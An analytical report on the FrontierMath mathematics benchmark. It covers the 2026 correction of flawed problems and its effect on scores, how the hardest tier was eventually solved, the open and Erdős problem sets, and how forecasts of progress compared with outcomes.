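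The other two cases affected scores on Tier 4. In one, the checking script had an error, so Epoch regraded the stored answers, and five OpenAI entries gained credit (GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three reasoning settings). In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the old answers were unusable. Epoch corrected the statement and gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

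### The 2026 review

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in Tiers 1–4. It believed most of the flags were valid, but it held back new scores until people had checked the problems thoroughly. Epoch AI released the corrected version a month later and listed the changes in its changelog.

| Set | Original size | Corrected | Removed | Total affected | Unchanged |
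|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 128 (43%) | 172 (57%) |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 19 (38%) | 31 (62%) |
| Both | 350 | 135 | 12 | 147 (42%) | 203 (58%) |

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a paper by mathematicians, cites the same totals. A third of 350 is about 117, so Epoch changed or removed about 30 more problems than the AI-assisted review had flagged by May. Epoch repaired nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 but removed more than a third of those in Tier 4.

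Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". A wrong sign or a missing condition may take only one line to fix but can make the reference answer wrong.

Capable models make such errors much easier to find. When models solved under 2% of the problems, a failure on a problem with a wrong answer key looked like any other failure. Several capable models are unlikely to reach the same long number by chance, so if they agree on an answer that differs from the key, either the key is wrong or they share a mistake. A person still has to check the mathematics to find out which.

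Physicists found similar flaws in their own field's benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists examined cases from six of them. They first checked whether the problem was well posed and the reference solution correct. If both were, they judged whether the model had failed or the grader had rejected a correct answer.

On two of the benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the physicists repaired faulty problems where they could, for example by adding a missing boundary condition, and excluded the rest. They tried not to simplify the intended task. The study concluded that leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation.

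### How errors cap a score

A model's measured score S depends on how it does on the sound problems and on the flawed ones:

S = (1 − e) × s + e × c,

where e is the share of problems with errors, s is the share of sound problems the model solves, and c is the share of flawed problems on which it still gets credit.

If no flawed problem could earn credit (c = 0), a perfect model would score 57% on Tiers 1–3, where 43% of problems had errors. The best score of 2025, 40.7%, would then mean that the model solved 40.7/57.3, or about 71%, of the sound problems. If only the third of problems flagged in May had been impossible to get right, the model would have solved 61% of the rest.

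GPT-5.2's score of about 67% on what appears to be the corrected version falls between the two. Epoch publishes the same instructions, tools and token limits for both versions, so the scores are fairly comparable. If the repaired problems are about as hard as the others, the rise from 40.7% to 67% implies that about 39% of the original problems were effectively impossible to get right, with a sampling error of about five points either way. The illustration therefore only slightly overstated how many of the original problems were impossible.

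GPT-5.2 probably got credit for a few flawed problems. If errors were as common among the 290 scored problems as in the whole set, about 124 were flawed and 166 were sound. Solving 67% of the sound ones would give GPT-5.2 about 111 correct answers. Its original score corresponds to 118, which leaves about seven from flawed problems. The number could be anywhere from zero to about fifteen, which is a small part of the total.

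GPT-5.2's gain of about 26 points from the correction is evidence against the suspicion that it had memorised many of the solutions OpenAI had been given. OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the scored problems, of which perhaps 100 were flawed. A model that had memorised the solutions would have repeated many of the wrong answers and got credit for them before the correction, so it would have gained little from the correction or even lost points. OpenAI could still have benefited from its access in other ways.

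GPT-5.2's two scores also give a rough way to convert other results. The table compares that conversion with the simpler assumption that no flawed problem could earn credit. Apart from GPT-5.2's 67%, which was measured, the figures in the last two columns are estimates.

| Model | Original version | If no flawed problem earned credit | Using GPT-5.2's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | 2% | 3% | 3% |
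| o4-mini | 19% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-5, old token limit | 25% | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 66% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.7% | 71% | 67% (measured) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 87% | 82% |

The errors lowered the launch models' scores by only about a point, so FrontierMath would have been very hard for them even without the errors. More capable models lost more points, with GPT-5.2 losing 26 and GPT-5.4 Pro perhaps more than 30.

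The original scores therefore understated how fast models improved in 2025. Between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the best score rose by 22 points (about three a month) on the original version, but by about 36 points (over four a month) after conversion. Some of the gain came from the larger token budget that Epoch introduced in November.

The conversion also makes the June 2026 rise in the record score look smaller. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% in March would be about 82% on the corrected version, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 87% three months later. By this estimate, the correction accounts for about 32 of the 37 points between the two records. On the original version, GPT-5.4 Pro was already close to the highest possible score, and no model could have reached the 85% threshold that forecasters had chosen in 2024.

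### Whether errors caused the apparent ceiling

By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the scored problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. In June 2026, Epoch left 57% of the problems in those tiers unchanged. The match could mean that models had already solved every sound problem and were failing only on the flawed ones.

The errors can't fully explain why the number of problems solved, 165, is so close to the number of sound problems, about 166. For that, models would have to have solved almost every sound problem and none of the flawed ones, but GPT-5.2 seems to have earned credit on a few flawed problems in a single run. Over 127 runs, various models had many more chances to earn such credit by guessing what an author had meant or repeating an author's mistake.

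Models had solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once and had never solved the other 125. The next table shows what the 165 solved problems would imply under different assumptions about the flawed problems.

| Flawed problems that had earned credit | Sound problems solved | Flawed share of the 125 unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 124 (0%) | 165 of 166 (99%) | 99% |
| 12 of 124 (10%) | 153 of 166 (92%) | 90% |
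| 25 of 124 (20%) | 140 of 166 (84%) | 79% |
| 37 of 124 (30%) | 128 of 166 (77%) | 70% |
| 71 of 124 (57%) | 94 of 166 (57%) | 42% |

The last row assumes that errors make no difference to whether a model gets credit, but GPT-5.2's jump rules that out. GPT-5.2 got credit on about 6% of the flawed problems in one run, so 10–20% is a reasonable guess for all the runs together. If so, errors explain roughly 80–90% of the problems that no model had solved.

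Epoch AI had estimated that the models could not solve about 58 of the sound problems. If the same guess of 10–20% is right, only 13 to 26 sound problems were still unsolved, and the models might have solved some of those with more attempts.

Errors would also explain why extra attempts helped less and less. GPT-5's total levelled off at 134 solved problems after 32 runs, which is low out of 290 but high out of 166. GPT-5 also failed all of Epoch's extra attempts at ten unsolved problems. If most of the unsolved problems were flawed, about eight or nine of those ten were too, so those failures are weak evidence of GPT-5's limits.

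Flawed and unsolved problems may overlap partly because of how the review worked. Reviewers have less reason to suspect an error when models repeatedly reach the answer in the key, so an AI-assisted review is likely to concentrate on problems that models fail. The errors it finds are still real, but it could miss others in problems where models make the same mistake as the author.

The share of problems that models have solved can be well below the share that are sound, as Tier 4 shows. By January 2026, models had solved 17 of its 48 scored problems at least once, or 35%, according to Epoch AI, while 62% of the tier's problems later needed no change. Even if all 17 were sound, about 13 other sound problems remained unsolved. Difficulty was therefore still holding down Tier 4 scores when errors were the main limit in Tiers 1–3.

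### What stayed the same

Epoch AI reported that scores on the corrected version were higher "across the board" but that the models ranked in a similar order. Errors that reduced every model's score by about the same proportion would produce this pattern. They would also have narrowed the gaps between models. A 10-point difference on sound problems would have appeared as about six points on the original version, making close competitors harder to tell apart.

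Correcting the errors showed that the percentages had been far too low, but it left the models' rankings largely unchanged. This partly supports Matolcsi, who had found FrontierMath percentages hard to interpret but thought the test was probably still useful for comparing models. One contributor to the benchmark, commenting under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, had also found it hard to say what 30%, 60% or 85% would mean, because the problems varied so much.

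Neither of them had argued that errors were hiding much of the models' ability. Correcting the errors does not address Matolcsi's objection that some problems needed few ideas, because a problem can still need few ideas after it is fixed.

The corrected version may contain errors too. Claude Fable 5 failed about 37 of the 285 scored problems in Tiers 1–3, and some of those could have faults that neither the models nor the reviewers noticed. If five were faulty, Fable 5's score on the other 280 would be nearly 89% instead of 87%. Undetected errors in the problems Fable 5 failed can therefore affect its score much less than errors affected scores in the original version.

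Epoch has since begun to audit other tests. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to give readers a consistent source of information on AI benchmark quality.

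## How long did the hardest problems, Tier 4, hold out?

The last Tier 4 problem went unsolved for about 14 months. When Epoch launched the tier on 11 July 2025, the best model solved three of the 48 scored problems. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported that AI models had solved every problem at least once (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Epoch had thought some of them might take AI decades to solve.

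Models reached some of the answers in ways the problem writers had not intended. AI also began to solve real research problems before it had solved all of Tier 4. In May 2026, when no system had yet scored 50% on the tier, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry.

### How mathematicians wrote the problems

After the results of o3 and o4-mini, the base set was likely to become too easy for the best models soon, so Epoch commissioned problems that would challenge even an academic mathematician. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes how Epoch got them.

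The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems were mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers. According to 量子位, each spent a few weeks on a small research project in their own field, then condensed the result into one question that a program could mark. A solver can avoid repeating the research by finding a quicker way to the answer.

An author earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. The authors signed a non-disclosure agreement and discussed the work only on the messaging app Signal, to keep the problems out of training data.

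Progress was slow, so in May 2025 Epoch invited 30 mathematicians to Berkeley, California, for a weekend to finish the last batch. They split into groups of six and competed to write problems that they could solve but o4-mini could not. They ended up with ten.

Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia who helped lead and judge the meeting, told Scientific American that on the Saturday he gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level problem. The model spent two minutes on the relevant literature, tried a simpler version for practice, and reached a correct answer within about ten minutes. Ono said he had never seen a model reason like that and found it frightening.

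The article relies heavily on Ono, who worked as a freelance consultant for Epoch. He called his problem an open question, which seems to conflict with the rule that participants had to be able to solve their own problems. Yang Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences compared o4-mini to a very good graduate student, but warned that it had mastered "proof by intimidation", sounding so confident that people might not check its work. Two months later, o4-mini scored 6% on the finished tier.

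That low score may partly reflect how Epoch chose the problems. Epoch paid authors for problems that o4-mini failed to solve. If o4-mini could solve a problem in half of its attempts, an author who tested it once had an even chance of seeing it fail and submitting the problem as too hard. This selection lowered the scores of o4-mini and any model with similar weaknesses, but not necessarily those of a model trained differently. The effect can't have been very large, because o4-mini still had the best score of any model at launch.

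### What people expected

Epoch described some Tier 4 problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026, *AI co-mathematician*). Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that AI would solve some within 5 or 10 years but might not solve others for 50 (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*).

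Epoch's statement and the upper end of Pak's range are about the few hardest problems, so we can infer little from them about the average score. A model could have solved 45 of the 50 problems within a year without contradicting either.

Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* estimated the best single-attempt score by the end of 2025. The market opened on the day Tier 4 launched but drew only 16 traders. In December 2025 they gave a 61% chance to a score between 10% and 20%, 22% to one between 20% and 30%, and 5% to one between 30% and 40%. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19% by then, so these probabilities show what traders expected from the last few weeks of the year, not what they had expected in July.

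The best published score at the end of the year was still 19%, or nine problems. One more correct answer would have moved it into the next range. The timing of publication mattered even more, because OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 models on 11 December but Epoch did not publish its test of GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 31%, until January.

### From 6% to 98%

The table lists the successive records on the original version of Tier 4. The last column gives the number of problems that at least one AI system had solved by then, in any attempt.

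| Date | System | How Epoch ran it | Score | Problems ever solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini, high effort | Usual scaffold | 6% (3 of 48) | 3 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Web app, then usual scaffold | 13% (6 of 48) | 9 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Usual scaffold | 19% (9 of 48) | Not reported |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | By hand on the ChatGPT website | 31% (15 of 48) | 17 |
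| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Before the model's release | 38% (18 of 48) | 20 |
| Spring 2026 | AI co-mathematician | Google's own software, no token limit | 48% (23 of 48) | 25 |

The 25 in the last row is a calculation. Zheng and colleagues report that Google's AI co-mathematician solved three problems that no earlier system had solved and failed two that others had. It must therefore have solved 20 of the 22 previously solved problems, and its three new ones brought the number solved by at least one system to 25.

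The AI co-mathematician is a research assistant made up of many AI agents. A coordinating agent divides the work among several approaches, and other agents search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review the results. For this test, Google gave the system up to 48 hours per problem and turned off its ability to ask a person for help. Epoch's staff entered the problems, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

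The system runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 19% by itself. The added software and computation raised the number of solved problems from nine to 23, a larger gain than that from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro. On a separate Google test, the reviewing agents found several logical errors in the system's theoretical work on a combinatorics problem, and the system eventually corrected them. Other models had made similar errors without correcting them.

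After the June 2026 correction, 41 Tier 4 problems counted towards scores.

| Date | Model | Who ran the test | Score, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Epoch | 73% (30 of 41) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Epoch | 88% (36 of 41) |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83% (34 of 41) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 97.6% (40 of 41) |

GPT-5.5 had solved 17 problems, or 35%, on the original version. The repairs alone can't account for its rise to 30. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 problems as corrected, so even if the model had solved all of them and repeated its 17 earlier successes, it would have reached only 29. At least one more success, and probably several, came from luck or from a change in how Epoch ran the model.

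The correction explains most of the jump in the record from 48% to 88%. About 30 of the 48 original problems were sound. If the AI co-mathematician earned no credit on the faulty ones, it solved 23 of those 30, or roughly 77%. By that estimate, Claude Fable 5 improved on that score by about 11 points instead of 40.

量子位 reports that Epoch found models have now solved every problem, and that Astra solved the last one. The report is second-hand, but OpenAI's results make it plausible. Astra failed only one problem in the run that OpenAI published, so the claim is true if any model has solved that problem in any attempt. Solving every problem across many attempts is a much weaker achievement than a perfect score in a single run, which no model had reached. The claim also does not cover the seven problems that Epoch removed.

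### How much luck was in the scores

On Tier 4's 48 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 3 points on the base set's 290 problems. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro beat the record held by Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, which Epoch AI said was not statistically significant. 量子位 reports a score of 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 on the corrected version, while Epoch reports 88%, also a difference of one problem.

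Technical failures can matter more than this. Connection errors stopped three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts from finishing, so its 19% could have been as high as 25%. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 solved one problem, but Epoch AI lost eight other attempts to errors and time-outs. Its score could have been anywhere from 2%, well below o4-mini's, to 19%, three times o4-mini's.

Even Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5 is uncertain. Fable 5 failed five problems and Astra failed one, but only problems that one model solved and the other failed can separate them. If Fable 5 also failed the problem that Astra failed, four problems separate them, all in Astra's favour. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. If Fable 5 solved that problem, the split is five to one, and two equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about one time in five.

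OpenAI also lists each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, which can add a problem or two by luck. That can easily change the order of the models near the top, but it can't explain the rise from three solved problems to 40.

### How the models found the answers

In January 2026 Epoch AI published comments from several authors whose problems GPT-5.2 Pro had solved. The number theorist Dan Romik was impressed. Joel Hass, who studies geometry and low-dimensional topology, suggested a harder version of his problem, and the model solved that too. Ono's review of the solution to his problem was favourable overall, but he thought the written explanation lacked rigour.

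Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, wrote two of the solved problems. Both solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

A simple example shows how such a shortcut can work, although Pantone's problems were far harder. Suppose a problem asks for the exact long-run growth rate of the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A mathematician would derive the rate from the rule, but a solver with a computer can calculate the first hundred terms, divide each by the one before, and see the ratios approach 1.6180339887…. The solver can then recognise this number as (1 + √5)/2, which is the exact answer, without proving that it is correct.

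Models can also find shortcuts in the literature. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before. According to a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, it apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that made much of the intended work unnecessary. Finding such a paper is useful in real research, but it is not the skill the author meant to test.

Skipping the proof does not always work. One author, whose problem was still unsolved in January 2026, thought that models made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had needed a proof when he came across the problem in his own research. Trying to prove the assumption might have revealed that the truth was more subtle. This problem resembles the finite-field sample, where the obvious pattern eventually fails.

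The last problem solved was also one of Pantone's. According to 量子位, he told readers that AI had previously found numerical shortcuts to his problems, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. By then he found it hard to be surprised. His comments suggest that the models of late 2025 got some answers without doing the intended mathematics, and that at least one later model did the mathematics. Epoch published comments on only a handful of solutions, so outsiders can't tell how common shortcuts were across the tier.

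A test that grades full proofs better shows what the answer-only format leaves out. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages each. Thirty experts marked the anonymous solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model, solved nine. The reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

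Seven out of ten is well below 97.6%, but First Proof's problems may be harder, and with only ten problems the standard error is about 14 points. The result is still far better than the 5% or less that early-2025 models scored on written olympiad proofs.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Every Tier 4 problem has a known answer, which its author found in a few weeks. To test whether AI could go beyond known mathematics, Epoch launched *FrontierMath: Open Problems* in early 2026, with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A program can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one yet. For example, a program may be able to confirm quickly that a polynomial has a certain property, even if finding such a polynomial is very hard.

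The contributing mathematicians rated each problem's importance on a four-step scale from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". They also guessed how long the best-suited specialist would need for an even chance of solving it. The guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, and many of the mathematicians considered them close to noise.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the open problems when Epoch first tested it in March 2026. Later that month, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the same model to prove a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove in several attempts. Brian had rated the problem moderately interesting and planned to publish the solution. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* adds that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time on Epoch's scaffold.

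One of those models was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored only 19% on Tier 4. A model that failed most of the test problems could still solve an open problem that two specialists had failed to solve. An unsolved problem is not always harder than a solved one, because sometimes few people have tried it or nobody has tried the right method.

On 31 July 2026, Epoch removed this conjecture from the benchmark because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. In early March it had removed another problem for which an AI had produced a solution, because it judged that no solution would be publishable in its own right. Epoch had asked for importance ratings in advance so that nobody could belittle a result after an AI achieved it. The removals may only correct bad ratings, but they make it hard to say how important the early successes were.

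More important problems were solved that August. One asked for a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃, which the contributors had rated a "major advance". A team of mathematicians working with AI solved it, and one of them thought it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Another problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic credited the solution to three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally counted the matrix as solved by AI and M₂₃ as solved by humans. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for shared work.

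### The Erdős problems and OpenAI's proofs

AI companies had announced larger results by then. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a much-studied problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 1 August the company published new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which it had obtained with Astra before the model's release.

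Announcements like these do not show how often AI fails. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Choosing the right problem also matters a lot. According to a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved one of the results, the existence of groups that are not "sofic", in ordinary chat sessions.

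FrontierMath Erdős also counts the problems that models fail to solve. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures he considered the most difficult and interesting of those still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and that the four other models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

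Astra's scores of 3% here and 97.6% on Tier 4 became public in the same month. The gap comes partly from the problems, since many of the ones Bloom chose have gone unsolved for decades, and partly from Lean, which requires every step to follow from results already in its library. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the library lacked one deep theorem. A model could find a correct argument for an Erdős problem but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

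Astra also disproved Problem 1 on Bloom's website during the benchmark run, but the solution did not count toward its score because the $405 cost was over budget.

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections of members have the same sum. One such set is 1, 2, 4 and 8. Another is 3, 5, 6 and 7, which has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, with enough numbers, the largest can be as small a share of 2ⁿ as one likes.

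With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Its 172 attempts at 56 of the others all failed, which suggests that more money would have helped with only some of them.

OpenAI published over 700 AI-generated proofs in October 2026, including solutions to many of Bloom's problems. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That was a quarter of the list, less than two months after Epoch announced the benchmark. The count is not comparable with Astra's 3% because it includes solutions from anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help. But Bloom estimated in August that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before he made the list.

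## Which forecasts were right?

The median forecast in AI Digest's survey, 40%, was the most accurate of the early forecasts for the end of 2025. The best score on the original version of Tiers 1–3 was 40.7%. The match was partly luck, because the median combined very low forecasts made before o3 with rather high ones made after it. It also depended on faulty answer keys in the original version. GPT-5.2, which almost certainly set the 2025 record, scored about 67% on the corrected version, close to a forecast that had looked far too high.

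### Forecasts for the end of 2025

People kept making forecasts after the survey closed in January 2025. In May, Anson Ho of Epoch wrote that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Traders in Manifold's market *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* bet on the same outcome.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, began surveying a panel of experts in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy specialists. The institute put the same questions to 60 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and to 1,400 members of the US public.

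| Forecaster | Date | Claim for the end of 2025 | Gap from the outcome, 40.7% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu | Around launch | 25%, 80% interval 14–60% | 16 points too low | Too low, but inside the interval |
| AI Digest survey, before o3 | Nov–Dec 2024 | About 11% | 30 points too low | Far too low |
| AI Digest survey, after o3 | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | About 51% | 10 points too high | Too high |
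| AI Digest survey, everyone | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 40% | 1 point too low | Right |
| Metaculus, 15 forecasters | February 2025 | 66% | 25 points too high | Far too high |
| Ho | May 2025 | Over 50% | At least 9 points too high | Too high |
| Expert panel | Mid-2025 | 31% | 10 points too low | Too low |
| US public | Mid-2025 | 27% | 14 points too low | Too low |
| Manifold, 44 traders | Mid-2025 | 55% | 14 points too high | Too high |
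| Metaculus, 22 forecasters | Later | 42% | 2 points too high | Right |

The forecasts seem to have depended heavily on the score that forecasters started from. The Manifold question gave OpenAI's 25.2% for o3 as the record, and the Metaculus forecasters of February 2025 had just seen OpenAI report 32% for o3-mini. Both groups forecast too high. The institute told its panel that the best score was o4-mini's 19%, as measured by Epoch, and the panel forecast too low. In mid-2025 the experts and the Manifold traders were 24 points apart on the same question.

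The Metaculus forecast of February 2025 was also too confident. It gave a 50% chance to a score between 52% and 78%, and the actual score was well below that range. The Metaculus community later lowered its forecast to 42%, but forecasters have less left to predict late in the year.

The experts were less confident. Murphy and colleagues asked them for a range with a 50% chance of containing the score, and the median lower and upper ends were 23% and 41%. The actual score was just inside that range. But three-quarters of the experts gave a central forecast of 37.5% or less, so most underestimated the models. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

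One panellist identified the right trend, writing that scores had been jumping by about 5 points "every couple of months". Four such jumps from 19% in April give 39% in December. Murphy and colleagues noted that actual progress had been slightly slower, but even 4 points every two months would have given 35%, closer to the actual score than the panel's median.

### The shift after o3

Epoch AI reported that the survey's median forecast before o3 was "around 30% below" the outcome and the median after o3 was "around 10% too high". It did not say whether these were percentages of the outcome or percentage points, and the two readings imply very different medians.

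| Reading | Median before o3 | Median after o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages of 40.7% | About 28% | About 45% |
| Percentage points | About 11% | About 51% |

Binksmith and colleagues wrote that o3's 24% had already exceeded the median forecast of the people who answered before the announcement. That median therefore can't have been 28%, so Epoch must have meant percentage points, which puts the median before o3 at about 11%. If Epoch used the percent sign the same way both times in the sentence, the median after o3 was about 51%.

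The announcement therefore raised the median forecast by about 40 points, although it raised the best reported score by only 22. Before o3, respondents expected the record to rise by about 9 points, from 2% to 11%. Afterwards they not only started from a higher score but also expected faster progress, with the record rising by about 27 points, from 24% to 51%.

Their forecasts were slightly too high, and Ho later admitted to the same mistake. But some of the error came from the starting figure. The survey's 24% was an estimate based on OpenAI's test, while Epoch's highest recorded score for o3 was 18.7%. Adding the forecast gain of 27 points to 18.7% gives about 46%, which would have halved the error.

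The survey's median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it depended on how many people happened to answer before and after OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. If the announcement had come after the survey closed, the median would have been about 11%, and if it had come before the survey opened, about 51%.

### How the survey did on other tests

The survey's other benchmark questions help to show how much of the FrontierMath result was luck. Three of them also used percentages.

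| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low | 76.5% of 132 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | 87.0% of 146 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low | 85.8% of 127 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 70.0% of 130 |

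On a fifth test, RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine-learning problems and isn't scored in percentages, the median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. The forecasters were good overall, but their medians for SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and Cybench missed by 13 points on average, so their error of less than one point on FrontierMath was much smaller than usual.

The Cybench miss has two likely causes. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test, since these would attract scrutiny. The survey also told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, and this 10-point difference is half the size of the error.

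Respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach the maximum, but the scores fell short. Epoch doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because separate analyses put the test's error rate at 5–10% and models had solved 87% of its problems at least once in Epoch's runs. Epoch thought chance might explain the difference.

The respondents' intervals were about the right width. On FrontierMath, 101 of the 132 valid intervals (76.5%) contained the outcome, against a target of 80%. This alone is weak evidence of calibration, because all 132 intervals were for the same outcome, and a final score of 15% or 75% would have made the same people look badly overconfident. The five benchmarks together are a better test, and 557 of their 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome. Epoch revised the OSWorld outcome upwards after publication, which may change the 81% slightly.

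Across the five benchmarks, participants who expected High-Level Machine Intelligence by 2030 made slightly less accurate forecasts than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Besiroglu's forecast

The outcome was 16 points above Besiroglu's median and inside the 80% interval of 14–60%, a little under halfway from the median to the top. If the upper half of the forecast was roughly bell-shaped, the forecast implied a little over a one in four chance of a score at least that high.

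Besiroglu's forecast was good given that only one set of scores existed at the time, all of them 2% or less. Survey respondents who answered before o3 had a median of 11%, which was below the bottom of Besiroglu's interval and about twice as far from the outcome as Besiroglu's median.

The interval also covered almost half of all possible scores, so the result was unlikely to fall outside it. Its asymmetry was more informative, because it extended further above Besiroglu's median than below it, and the score did come out above the median.

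### Prices on Manifold during 2025

Traders on Manifold's version of the survey question first overestimated the score, then underestimated it. In February 2025 they gave a 59% chance to a score of 50% or more and a 12% chance to a score between 40% and 45%, the range that turned out to be right. By autumn they gave a 57% chance to a score below 35% and only a 9% chance to the correct range.

The low autumn price was understandable because the best single run at that time had scored 29%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 then raised the record by 12 points in the last seven weeks of the year. Some of that rise may have come from the larger token budget that Epoch introduced in November, which had raised GPT-5's score by four points.

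Traders on this market also argued about whose scores should count. One considered OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini meaningless because the company had tested it under conditions nobody else had used. Bayesian, who had opened several of the other markets, replied that OpenAI had tested a complete AI system and had not cheated. The choice of source made no difference to this question, because OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 and Epoch's final figure for the year were both between 40% and 41%.

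OpenAI's score of 32% settled Bayesian's question about a score above 30% in January 2025. If only Epoch's scores had counted, traders would have waited until Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in November, and the answer would still have been "yes".

### Forecasts for 2026

Manifold's market on the year a model would first score at least 80%, with one attempt per problem, shows how much o3 changed longer-term expectations. The last column adds up the chances for all years through 2026.

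| Date of price | First in 2025 | First in 2026 | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, before o3 | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | 26% | 48% | 74% |
| Mid-2025 | 16% | 41% | 57% |

No model reached 80% in 2025, so the traders who put the chance of that at only 5% before o3 were closer than those who later put it at 26%. Claude Fable 5 passed 80% on the corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026. Manifold prices in both spring and mid-2025 had implied that 2026 was the most likely year for a model to reach 80%.

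For 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, instead forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. When she wrote her forecast in Planned Obsolescence, the best model scored 154 and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly what one more year of that trend would give.

An index value can be converted into an expected score on any test in the index. Cotra took a value of 169 to mean about 85% on Tiers 1–3, but she expected the actual score to be nearer 80% because progress would probably slow as scores approached the maximum.

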